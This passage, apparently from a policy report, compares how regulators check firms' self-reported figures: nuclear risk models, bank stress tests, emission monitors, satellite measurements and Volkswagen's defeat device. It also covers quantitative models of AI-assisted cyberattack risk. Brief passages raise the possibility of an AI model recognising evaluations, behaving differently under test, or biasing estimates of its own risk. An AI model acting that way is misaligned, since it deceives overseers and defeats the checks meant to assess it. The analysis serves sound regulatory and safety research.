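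NRC staff estimated that access to the operators' models would cost between $6.5 million and $16.9 million in 2019, compared with $5.4 million to maintain the agency's own, and would still cost slightly more by 2025. Operators use at least four software packages, so analysts would have to learn several systems and would find it harder to study many plants at once. The estimates were rough because operators were reluctant to share detailed cost data and the NRC never finished the analysis. Still, an independent check on each nuclear plant is inexpensive at $5.4 million a year, or about $55,000 per reactor.

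In January 2017, one operator made a narrower request, that the NRC use the operator's model to rate a safety problem whenever the two models differed significantly and the operator's was peer-reviewed and more detailed. The more detailed model may well be the better one, but the NRC would then give up its own estimate just when there was a significant difference to explain.

### When the two models disagree

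The gaps can be much larger for serious safety violations. *Atomic Speedometers* (Lochbaum, 2015) compared the NRC's results with the owners' for serious violations since 2000 and found that the NRC's were always higher, by factors of 2 to nearly 800. Lochbaum, who was then running the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, concluded that the models were useless for making decisions until they agreed more closely.

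The gap was smallest for an emergency shutdown facility at the Oconee plant and largest for flood protection at Watts Bar. In half of the twelve comparisons, the NRC's figure was at most about seven times the owner's. One faulty valve at Browns Ferry appears twice, marked "high" and "low", with factors of about 4 and 100.

These factors are compatible with the 2005 benchmark because the two comparisons measured different things. The benchmark compared the total risk of a plant in normal condition, while Lochbaum's figures concern the increase in risk from one fault. Two models can agree on total risk and still disagree widely about the added risk from, say, a missing flood barrier, because that depends almost entirely on how often floods occur and whether the staff could cope. Three of the four largest gaps concerned flooding, which the benchmark left out.

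The choice of cases also inflates the gap. Lochbaum looked only at violations in the NRC's two most serious categories, which begin at an increase of about 10⁻⁵ a year. A violation that really adds 6 × 10⁻⁶ would enter the sample if the NRC's estimate were double the true figure, but not if it were half of it. The sample would therefore lean towards high NRC estimates even if the agency erred equally often in both directions. A fair comparison would also include the violations that the NRC rated as minor.

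Selection could easily explain a factor of two or three, but hardly one of 800. The gaps matter in practice because each category spans a factor of ten, so a tenfold disagreement usually moves a violation from one category to the next. Industry representatives call the NRC's models too pessimistic. NRC staff told the inspector general that the differences came mostly from the inputs and conditions each side assumed, and much less from the structure of the models. Both could be right, and it's impossible to tell from the ratios alone which side was closer to the truth.

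Risk analysts can differ widely even when none of them has a stake in the answer. Around 2000, seven teams in a European project called ASSURANCE separately analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) compared the results and found large differences in both the estimated frequencies and the estimated consequences of the same accidents, with some frequencies orders of magnitude apart. The teams that used probabilities still agreed well on which accidents mattered most, but teams that looked only at the worst consequences could produce a completely different ranking.

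So a tenfold gap between a firm's estimate and its regulator's is weak evidence of dishonesty. For the same reason, a regulator can be more confident using a second model to decide what to inspect first than to decide whether a plant is just above or below a limit.

### Stress tests and shared borrowers

Bank supervisors in the United States give much more weight to their own models. Under a law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve regularly tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession. It invents the recession, specifying how unemployment, house prices and markets would change, and collects detailed data from the banks on their loans and securities. It then calculates each bank's losses and income over nine quarters with models it developed independently of the banks. Since 2020, the result has determined part of the capital a bank must hold.

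Banks also run the scenario through their own models, and have often projected a smaller fall in capital than the Fed did. The banks may be optimistic, but the Fed also leans towards caution by policy, so the gap doesn't measure the banks' bias. More direct evidence comes from Europe, where banks calculate the losses themselves under supervisors' rules. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) compared the European tests of 2014 and 2016. Model changes reduced losses most at the banks that faced the largest rise in losses from riskier loans and a harsher scenario.

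For years the Fed published only outlines of its models, and banking groups sued it over the secrecy in December 2024. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish detailed documentation of the models and to invite comments on the models, major changes to them, and each year's scenarios. In early 2026 it left banks' existing stress-test requirements in place until 2027 so it could consider comments on the models first.

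Michael Barr, a Fed governor who opposed the proposal, warned that banks would use the details to reduce their measured risk without reducing their actual risk. For example, if a model applied one loss rate to all mortgages whose borrowers have a credit score above 700, a bank that knew this could hold more of the riskiest loans in that group, which pay more interest but require no extra capital. Banks might also copy the Fed's model and stop thinking about risks it leaves out.

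Supporters of disclosure reply that a bank should be able to inspect a calculation that can raise its capital requirement by billions, and that outsiders may find mistakes in it. They add that a new scenario each year makes it harder to tune a portfolio to the test. These are good reasons, especially because the Fed's figure replaces the bank's own rather than just prompting questions about it.

Publishing a model can also discourage a regulator from updating it, if every change needs a round of public comment. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies, wrote its stress test into a formal rule. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) found that the regulator never updated the model's equations or parameters while the rule was in force. The test also assumed too mild a fall in house prices, and the government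 had to rescue both companies in 2008.

A regulator can also compare firms' estimates with each other instead of building its own model. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published an exercise in which 32 banks estimated the risk of the same set of borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but differed on how risky they were. If every bank had used the median estimates, 22 banks' capital ratios would have moved by less than one percentage point from a 10 percent benchmark, and a few outliers' ratios would have moved by up to two points.

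Comparing each bank's estimate with the median identifies outliers with little work, but if most banks are too optimistic, the median is too. Many of the borrowers were governments, banks and large companies that rarely default, so there were few actual losses to check the median against.

In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Plosser and Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared the risk estimates that different banks reported for large loans they had made together. Banks with less capital, which gain most from a low estimate, tended to report lower risk than their partners. Honest differences in method have no obvious reason to vary with a bank's need for capital, so the pattern suggests bias. A regulator could compare many reported estimates in this way to detect a pattern of bias without knowing the true risk of any of the loans.

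### Models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The closest thing to a confirmatory model for AI comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a general method, which SaferAI then applied to nine kinds of cyberattack. The nine range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. As Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe, each model multiplies four factors:

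expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

For example, 100 criminal groups that each make 20 attempts a year, with a 5 percent chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success, would cause $20 million of damage a year. If AI raises each group's attempts to 30 a year and the chance of success to 8 percent, the damage rises to $48 million. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of getting through each step of the attack, such as breaking into the network and then moving between machines.

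SaferAI first estimated each factor without AI, from incident data and case studies, and had a cybersecurity expert review every risk model. It then asked how the factors would change if attackers could use an AI model able to solve certain tasks from Cybench and BountyBench, two public tests of hacking ability. No data connect scores on these tests with real attacks, so SaferAI had to ask experts. It approached 43, and nine agreed. They made estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revisited them. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to provide 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each.

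To combine the estimates, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a range of possible damage. Each run uses only one expert's values, so that one person's high estimate for attackers isn't mixed with another's low estimate for damage.

This took the experts too long to repeat for all nine scenarios. For the other eight, SaferAI used five copies of the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as simulated experts, each instructed to answer as a different kind of specialist. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

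SaferAI could compare the simulated experts with the human ones on the ransomware scenario. For the chances of success, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6 percent of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15 percent. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, their estimates were up to 70 percent lower. These differences multiply, so if all three quantities were 70 percent lower, the total would be 37 times lower. The humans did expect a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more closely, perhaps only because they were copies of the same model.

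In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated damage. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI, which lowers the average when much of the expected damage comes from rare, very damaging attacks. At least part of the fall therefore came from the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

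The models would need other changes before a regulator could compare them with a company's risk report. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI model, whereas a company's estimate accounts for its safeguards. They also leave out improvements in defence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds a factor for how a company releases its model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers, below 1 for restricted access, and possibly above 1 if anyone can download the model.

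All the values in that work are the researchers' illustrative guesses, and even the starting point is very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from about $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year worldwide, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, one thirtieth of the central figure. They reasonably treat the FBI figure as a minimum, because many victims never report. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

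No AI regulator has publicly reported running a model of this kind. The EU's code of practice requires state-of-the-art methods for modelling risks but doesn't define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) still treated the question of who should build and check such models as open. It reports on a workshop where some of the 22 experts wanted developers to produce the basic models and outsiders to challenge those models with independent information. This would resemble the arrangement for reactors, except that the NRC can send staff to the plant.

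Jackson and colleagues expect regulators to need several models for each risk. They argue that confidence in an answer should rise when models with different assumptions give similar results, and that even models with different damage estimates may rank the same safeguards as most effective. The ammonia and banking exercises support the second point, since rankings were more consistent than levels in both. Rankings can help a company choose between safeguards, but a regulator needs levels to enforce a risk limit.

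At present, the first point would seldom apply to AI. Researchers who model cyber misuse draw on the same few public tests, the same patchy crime statistics and the same few people who understand both AI and hacking. Anterola and colleagues also took the structure of their model from SaferAI's work, so agreement between the two models would mostly reflect their shared structure and sources.

Simulated experts make this problem worse. If a regulator used Claude to check Anthropic's estimate of the risk from Claude, a gap in Claude's training could lower both figures. Jackson and colleagues also warn that more capable models might recognise such an exercise and give biased answers.

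Regulators could avoid part of the problem by testing single factors, as the NRC does with its physics calculations. Jackson and colleagues suggest controlled trials that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers. Researchers could compare the results with the risk model's estimates before adding the results to the risk model. Such a trial could show that the assumed chance of success was wrong, but researchers would learn little from it about how many people will attempt an attack, one of the quantities on which the human and simulated experts disagreed most.

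## Measuring emissions at the source and from outside

Researchers can test single factors in an AI risk model, but pollution regulators can often measure total emissions, because they come out of a chimney or a pipe every day. The firm usually owns the instrument, so the regulator has to check whether it is accurate and whether the firm has found a way to evade it. Measurements taken outside the site can help with both.

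### Instruments in the chimney

Large power stations in the United States generally have continuous emission monitors, instruments that record the concentration of pollutants such as sulphur dioxide in the chimney gas. A second instrument measures the gas flow. The operator multiplies concentration by flow to get the mass emitted, and needs no emission factor.

Even an accurate monitor can give a wrong figure if it is badly placed, because the gas in a chimney may not be evenly mixed. Federal rules, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to Part 75* (2023), require operators to install the monitor where its readings represent the unit's total emissions. Operators must also check for drift, the difference that develops between the monitor's reading and a known reference value while the plant runs. The reference can be a cylinder of gas of known concentration, according to the Code of Federal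 Regulations' *40 CFR Part 60, Appendix F* (2013).

A more demanding check is the relative accuracy test. A testing team, often working from a van beside the chimney, measures the same gas with a separate reference method while the plant's own monitor runs. The team needs at least nine pairs of readings, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Chapter 1 Overview Accuracy, Precision and Bias in Continuous Emission Monitoring Systems* (2015). It then calculates

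RA = (|mean difference| + |confidence coefficient|) / reference mean

The confidence coefficient allows for chance variation between runs. With nine runs it is 2.306 × s / √9, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and 2.306 comes from a standard statistical table.

Suppose the reference readings average 100 parts per million, the monitor's readings average 96, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2.6. The confidence coefficient is 2, and the relative accuracy is (4 + 2) / 100, or 6 percent. The usual limit for sulphur dioxide monitors in the US acid rain programme is 10 percent, so this monitor passes.

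But it also reads low, which could save the operator money, because power stations in the programme need an allowance for every ton they emit. The rules therefore include a separate test for bias. If the monitor reads low and the mean difference is larger than the confidence coefficient, as 4 is larger than 2, the operator must multiply later readings by

1 + 4/96 = 1.042

A later reading of 200 then counts as about 208. The operator gets no downward correction if its monitor reads high. In *Chapter 7 Sources of Bias in the Data Acquisition and Handling System* (2015), the EPA describes the multiplier as a regulatory remedy and advises operators to remove the cause of the bias instead. This is sensible because an error of 4 percent on the day of the test may be 1 percent or 8 percent a month later.

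The testing team may do more than nine runs and discard up to three, as long as nine remain, so an operator could sometimes turn a narrow failure into a pass by dropping the worst runs. A monitor that reads 15 percent low throughout will still fail, whichever runs the team discards. The bigger weakness is that the operator knows when the test will happen, and the test measures the monitor's accuracy only on that day. An operator could also switch the monitor off when emissions are high, so the programme has rules for missing data (discussed in a later section).

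### Test samples for water laboratories

Factories and sewage works that discharge into American rivers mostly monitor their own discharges. Their permits require them to sample the water, have a laboratory analyse it, and send the results to the authorities in a discharge monitoring report. If the laboratory makes an error, the reported load will be wrong too.

To find such errors, the EPA requires large dischargers, and some smaller ones, to take part in a yearly study in which laboratories analyse samples of known composition. *Development of Statistics and Limits for DMR-QA Studies* (1985) describes an early round, in which laboratories received small amounts of concentrate, diluted them with distilled water, and could test for 26 common pollutants. The EPA wanted to identify laboratories with serious problems so that officials could follow up.

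The samples are blind, meaning the laboratory doesn't know the right answer. If a sample contains 5 mg/L of a pollutant and the laboratory reports 3.5, the load figures it has been producing for the sewage works are probably too low as well. According to the EPA's *DMR-QA Study 40* (2020), the permit holder is responsible for making sure that an accredited provider grades the results, even if it uses an outside laboratory. This gives the firm a reason to choose its laboratory carefully.

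Not every discharger takes part in the EPA's *Discharge Monitoring Report-Quality Assurance Study Program*. The EPA accepts some state certification schemes as a substitute, so as of May 2024 it had fully exempted 12 states and partly exempted five, according to its page on the program.

Laboratories know when they are handling a test sample, so they can give it to their best analyst and run it twice. A regulator could learn more about their everyday work by having an ordinary customer submit the sample under its own name. That would still miss what happens before the bottle reaches the laboratory, such as an operator choosing to fill it at an hour when pollution is low.

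### Monitoring one day in six

The timing of measurements also matters for outdoor air. State and local agencies in the United States run a network of stations that measure particles in the air, and the EPA uses the results to decide whether each area meets the national standard. If an area fails, factories there face stricter rules and the local government may lose federal money for roads. To save money, many stations have operated only one day in six, on dates the EPA published a year ahead.

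Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study pollution on the five unmonitored days of each six-day cycle. The satellite instrument measures how strongly particles in a column of air block sunlight, and it passes over on monitored and unmonitored days alike. Zou compared the two around 1,193 stations from 2001 to 2013. A six-day cycle doesn't line up with weeks or seasons, so differences in weather and traffic should average out.

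Particle pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days. The gap was more than 7 percent when a county's particle level in the previous month had exceeded the annual standard, and undetectable when the air had recently been clean. The larger gap could change whether a county was found to meet the standard. If the air in a county averaged 15.2 micrograms per cubic metre on unmonitored days and the gap lasted all year, the station would record about 14.2, below the standard of 15 that then applied.

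Zou also checked for the gap where nobody had a reason to create one. It didn't appear around stations that ran every day, or around some 800 stations that measured other pollutants on the same calendar but had no standard to meet. After 490 stations closed, a gap of about 2 percent around them disappeared because pollution rose on the days they would have monitored. These results make it hard to attribute the gap to a quirk of the satellite or the calendar.

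The evidence on who was responsible is less direct. A single factory could do little to change a county's average, and factories rarely see last month's readings, but local governments do. Zou found that on monitored days, cities were about 10 percent more likely to issue a public air-quality warning asking people to drive less and save energy. This affected about 100 of 6,232 warnings, too few to explain the whole gap. Nobody had to falsify a reading, and the air on monitored days may really have been cleaner.

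More frequent monitoring might help. Zou found no significant gap at stations that ran one day in three. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), using data from 2014 to 2020, found that pollution near such stations was about 9 percent higher when they were off. It found a gap of about 4 percent even at daily stations, which stop only when something breaks or someone switches them off. Its result for stations that ran one day in six was inconclusive.

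Part of the disagreement may come from the inspector general's dataset, which combines satellite readings, weather and the stations' own measurements. The stations' measurements are missing on exactly the days in question, so the result could depend on how the dataset fills those gaps. Smoke or a power cut might also stop a daily station on a bad day without anyone intending it. The inspector general did not claim that its results showed malicious behaviour at any particular station.

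The EPA agreed to stop publishing the schedule widely and to check stations' readings regularly against other measurements. State and local agencies will still receive the schedule because they need it to run their stations. If Zou is right about the role of local governments, the people best placed to exploit the schedule will still have it. Daily monitoring would leave no schedule to exploit, but according to the EPA's 1993 figures it cost about $41,000 a year per station, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day. Zou estimated that the cheaper schedule saved about $12 million a year in total.

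An AI model that recognises when it is being evaluated could similarly behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Outsiders cannot independently observe ordinary use the way they can measure emissions by satellite. The closest substitute is a sample of usage records, but the developer holds those records.

### What changed when China automated its monitors

China's central government tried to make cheating harder by changing who could handle the data. Local environmental bureaus used to collect readings from their air-quality stations and report them without outside validation, even though officials' promotions depended partly on the results. From 2012, the government moved cities to a system that sends readings to the central government and the public in real time.

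*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) examines readings from 654 stations in 123 cities in the days around each city's change of reporting system. It uses PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, because the cities kept the same equipment and method for measuring it. Actual pollution would not be expected to jump on the day of the change, so a jump in the readings would suggest that the earlier ones were wrong.

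Reported PM10 rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre immediately after automation and stayed higher, but satellite readings showed no such jump. Greenstone and colleagues describe this as a 35 percent rise, relative to the post-automation average of 99.5. On those figures, about a third of the pollution had gone unreported before automation. Relative to the lower level reported before automation, the same rise would be more than 50 percent.

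The team could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities and found statistically significant underreporting in 33, with rises of more than 75 micrograms in 12 of them. Poorer and dirtier cities underreported more. Some of the missing pollution probably came from selective reporting. The old rules required only 12 hours of readings for a daily average, so an official could leave out the worst hours. The new rules required 20 hours.

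Local bureaus still controlled the equipment after automation. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that officials sprayed water near stations to lower the readings, and that some in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the air inlets. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private companies that it chose and paid directly.

Fisman and colleagues found that cities then began giving other public contracts to the company that ran their stations. The chance of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. After a city signed one, reported pollution fell but satellite readings did not. By a rough calculation, these contracts cancelled 65 to 130 percent of the reform's improvement in the cities that signed them. Real-time transmission protects a reading after it leaves the instrument, but a city could still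 influence the people who maintained it.

Power stations run their own emissions monitors. China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from coal plants in July 2014. In most regions the permitted concentration fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre, but in "key regions" with many people and dirty air it fell to 50. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared readings from the plants' chimney monitors with satellite measurements of the gas.

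The satellite can't separate two plants that stand close together. Karplus and colleagues had monitor data for 256 plants, but for the comparison they kept only 35 that made up at least half of the coal-power capacity within 35 kilometres. They report changes in log points, which are easy to convert to percentages:

| Region | Fall at the chimney monitors | Fall seen by satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Other regions (limit of 200) | 0.325 (about 28%) | 0.208 (about 19%) |
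| Key regions (limit of 50) | 0.509 (about 40%) | None (a rise of 0.004) |

Satellites also pick up sulphur dioxide from other sources, so the satellite figure should fall by less than the chimney figure. In the less strict regions, it fell by about 0.64 times as much. At the same ratio, it should have fallen by about 0.33 in the key regions. The satellite estimate there has a standard error of 0.10, so chance could hide a small fall but is unlikely to hide one that large.

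This is good evidence of a mismatch, though it doesn't establish fraud at any plant. The key-region sample was small, and the estimate of the reported fall was imprecise. The plants might have shifted production to dirtier boilers without monitors, in which case the readings would be accurate but would understate the plants' total emissions. But Karplus and colleagues found no sign that other nearby factories had raised their emissions, and plants in key regions often reported much better compliance just after several weeks of missing data. Nearly half of the plants there still reported breaking the strictest limit in June 2016, so manipulation was far from universal.

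### Working back from the air

Satellites, aircraft and towers measure concentrations, whereas regulators want tonnes. Researchers convert one into the other by working out how the wind carried the gas. In the simplest case, an aircraft flies across the plume downwind of a site and the researchers calculate

emission rate = wind speed × plume width × plume height × extra concentration

In a hypothetical example, wind blows past a gas plant at 5 metres per second. The plume is 1,000 metres wide, the gas has mixed evenly up to 500 metres, and the air in it contains 0.1 milligrams more methane per cubic metre than the air upwind. The plant emits 5 × 1,000 × 500 × 0.1 = 250,000 milligrams per second, or 900 kilograms an hour. If the true wind speed was 6 metres per second, the correct figure is 1,080 kilograms an hour. Even with an excellent methane sensor, the estimate can be no more accurate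 than the wind measurement.

When there are many sources, researchers use a weather model to calculate how much a tonne emitted from each source would raise the concentration at each sensor. They then look for the set of emissions that best fits all the readings, a method called inverse modelling. Two plants in the same direction from a sensor are hard to tell apart, because raising one estimate and lowering the other produces nearly the same readings.

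Researchers often start from the official inventory and change it only as much as they need to fit the readings. This works well when there are many readings, but with only a few, the resulting estimate stays close to the inventory, so agreement between the two is little evidence that the inventory is right. The NRC has the same difficulty when it uses operators' success criteria in its reactor models.

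The calculation is easier for the whole planet, at least for a gas that lasts for centuries, such as HFC-23. Factories produce HFC-23 as a by-product of making a refrigerant called HCFC-22, and they can burn it instead of releasing it. Over a century, a tonne of it warms the climate more than 12,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. If its concentration rises by one part per trillion in a year, the world has emitted roughly 12,000 tonnes more than the atmosphere destroyed, wherever the gas came from.

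China and India, which made most of the world's HCFC-22, began large programmes to cut HFC-23 emissions in 2015. Stanley and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated that these measures should have reduced global emissions by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017. Measurements of the air showed that emissions had risen, to about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, the highest on record. So either the reported cuts had not fully happened or factories were making unreported HCFC-22. The global total couldn't show which explanation was right or which factories were responsible.

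### Methane from oil and gas

The American oil and gas industry is the best-studied case of a gap between official emissions estimates and measured emissions. The EPA's national inventory relies heavily on emission factors for wells, valves and compressors. Company reports, which feed into the inventory, have used many of the same methods.

Alvarez, Zavala-Araiza and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain*, measured emissions from whole facilities from the ground and scaled up the results. They checked the method against aircraft measurements in areas that produced about 30 percent of American gas. They estimated that the supply chain emitted 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, plus or minus 2 million, about 60 percent more than the EPA's figure. Their estimate equals 2.3 percent of the gas produced, compared with the EPA's 1.4 percent,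 according to University of Michigan News' *Oil, gas methane emissions 60 percent higher than EPA reports* (2018).

Alvarez and colleagues thought the inventory probably missed emissions from malfunctioning equipment. Leak factors for storage tanks are based on tests of tanks, and few of those tests take place while a hatch is stuck open.

*US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues, 2024) combined 15 aerial campaigns over six regions that together produced 52 percent of the country's onshore oil and 29 percent of its gas. Aircraft miss small leaks, so the researchers estimated those with simulations. Methane emissions averaged about three times the official estimates. Sherwin told the Los Angeles Times that about 1 percent of sites produced roughly half of the emissions in most cases (*US energy industry methane emissions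 are triple what government thinks, study finds*, 2024).

It is very hard to get an accurate average from a small sample when emissions are distributed this unevenly. If 1 percent of sites produce half the methane, a team that visits 50 sites at random has about a 60 percent chance of seeing none of the big emitters (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6). It will then estimate total emissions at about half their true level, even if it measures every site perfectly. If it finds one big emitter, its estimate will be about 50 percent too high. Surveying nearly all the sites from the air avoids this problem.

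A regulator could not apply the factor of three as a correction everywhere, because the share of gas lost ranged from 0.75 percent in one region to 9.63 percent in another. Technology Networks' *Methane Emissions From US Fossil Fuel Facilities Are Nearly Three Times Higher* reported that the estimates for the surveyed parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado were equal to or below the EPA's. The six regions also don't represent the country. Sherwin told The Durango Herald that the team had not calculated a national average and had no measurements at night, when emissions might be lower.

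These differences in coverage may largely explain why the 2018 study found a 60 percent gap and the 2024 study a threefold one. Both found emissions above official estimates, as did later measurements by the Environmental Defense Fund, reported in *New data show US oil gas methane emissions over four times higher*. The fund, an advocacy group, also organised the field studies behind the 2018 estimate, so its results are not fully independent confirmation. These findings don't show that companies lied, because a firm that faithfully applied the EPA's factors could report a third of its true emissions without breaking any rule.

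The United States and the European Union have drawn different conclusions about reporting. In 2024 the EPA revised its reporting rules for oil and gas to include large releases and make more use of measurements. In September 2025, under a new administration, it proposed to end its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program for most industries and suspend it for most of the oil and gas sector until 2034. About 8,000 facilities had been reporting under the programme. Aircraft could still measure a region's methane without these reports, but researchers would lose the site-by-site figures they need for comparison and would find it harder to work out which emission factors were wrong.

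The EU's Methane Regulation, adopted in 2024, moves oil and gas operators in stages from emission factors towards measurements. Operators could use generic factors in their first reports, due in August 2025, but then had to quantify emissions source by source. From 2027 they must also measure whole sites. If a site's measurement differs significantly from the sum of its sources, the operator must look for the reason. This comparison could reveal a source missing from the operator's list, such as a stuck hatch. From 2027, importers must also show that the oil and gas they buy under new contracts comes from producers that monitor methane to an equivalent standard.

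### Searching the reports for odd numbers

Measuring every site is expensive, so regulators can also screen the reported figures for signs that they are wrong. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, tried this on the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which American plants report their yearly releases of several hundred chemicals. Plants can often estimate these releases instead of measuring them.

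De Marchi and Hamilton compared the reported trends with readings from the EPA's air monitors. If the plants in an area have halved their emissions of a chemical, as reported, nearby concentrations should fall too. They found that large reported drops were not always matched by similar drops in the air. Traffic, smaller businesses and changes in the wind can also affect concentrations, so one mismatch proves little, but a persistent pattern for one chemical should be explained.

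They also looked at the first digits of the numbers. In many sets of figures that span several orders of magnitude, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the rarest. Benford's law gives the share of numbers that begin with digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, 30.1 percent of figures begin with 1, 17.6 percent with 2, and only 4.6 percent with 9. This is roughly because a quantity growing at a steady rate has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow only about 11 percent to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer in the first range. Among 400 honestly reported figures, about 120 should begin with 1 and 18 with 9. People who make up numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. If they spread them perfectly, about 44 figures would begin with each digit.

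The air monitors' concentrations followed the expected pattern, but the plants' reports for lead and nitric acid did not. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore suspected that plants were not reporting these two chemicals accurately.

Honest data can fail the test. For many chemicals, plants may report a small release as a range, and the EPA's database converts a range of 11 to 499 pounds into 250. Enough of these entries would produce too many figures that begin with 2. Rounding and shared emission factors can also distort the digits. A regulator could reasonably use a bad result to decide where to send an inspector, but it would need other evidence to accuse anyone. The test also needs hundreds of figures that vary widely in size, so it would be useless for a single accident probability or the handful of risk ratings in an AI developer's report.

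A firm can also pass the test while lying. If it reduces every true figure by 30 percent, the results will still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the numbers by a constant doesn't change the pattern. Comparing trends won't catch this either if the firm takes off the same share every year. Someone has to measure the plant's actual emissions to detect it.

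## Testing the product itself: vehicles and AI models

Regulators can't measure every car's emissions on the road, so they test a few examples of each model before the maker may sell it. This is called certification in the United States and type approval in Europe. The car runs on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The EU's current test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), takes 30 minutes and simulates about 23 kilometres of driving. Because the speeds and temperature are the same for every car, buyers and regulators can compare the results.

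In the United States, vehicle makers run most of the tests themselves and report the results to the EPA, which has said that it repeats about 15 to 20 percent of the fuel-economy tests in its own laboratory. Retesting only one model in five, chosen at random, would be a decent deterrent. A maker that invented the result for one model would have a 20 percent chance of being caught, and a maker that invented five results would have a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

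But a repeat test only shows whether the car gives the same result under the same conditions. If the car behaves differently on rollers than on the road, the regulator will get the maker's figure every time, even if it tests every model.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with a defeat device, a feature that makes a product behave better under test than in use. According to the EPA, software in the engine computer detected when the car was being tested from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced their effect on the road, where the car released far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

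The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. The ICCT expected the cars to do well because US limits were stricter than European ones. The team connected portable instruments in the cars to the exhaust pipes. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments and roads were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high readings. Both Volkswagens passed the standard laboratory test at the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator.

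The road measurements showed a problem but not its cause. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars in December 2014 to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that emissions on the road were still too high. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after the regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. The EPA then said that about 482,000 cars in the United States had emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the defeat device.

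Volkswagen's admission came more than a year after a good measurement, and regulators obtained it partly because the company needed their approval for its next models. A university team with the same data but no power to withhold approval might still have been arguing with Volkswagen about driving conditions.

Regulators responded by making tests harder to recognise. Within days of announcing the violation, the EPA told carmakers it might test any car under other conditions drivers could reasonably meet in normal use. In the EU, new models have had to pass a test on public roads since September 2017, under rules that officials had begun to prepare before the scandal. At first, a diesel car could emit 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams, partly because portable instruments are less accurate. The EU later tightened the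 road limit.

National authorities in the EU must also test cars already in use to verify their official carbon dioxide values, according to the European Commission's first report on real-world emissions. These checks can change a carmaker's figures. In its decision on carmakers' 2024 results, the European Commission (2026) took a deviation that such a check had found in one family of cars and applied it to every car in that family first registered that year.

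### Official and actual fuel use

Since 2021, new cars in the EU have also had to carry a meter that records how much fuel they use and how far they travel. The Commission compares the results with the official laboratory values to calculate what the European Environment Agency calls the real-world gap:

gap = (emissions on the road − official emissions) / official emissions

Carbon dioxide emissions can be calculated from the fuel burned, so the meter doesn't need to analyse the exhaust. Garages read the meter during repairs and, since 2023, inspectors have read it at periodic inspections if the owner agrees. Some cars send their data to the maker wirelessly, and new models must do so if they are approved under the EU's latest standard, which took effect in November 2026.

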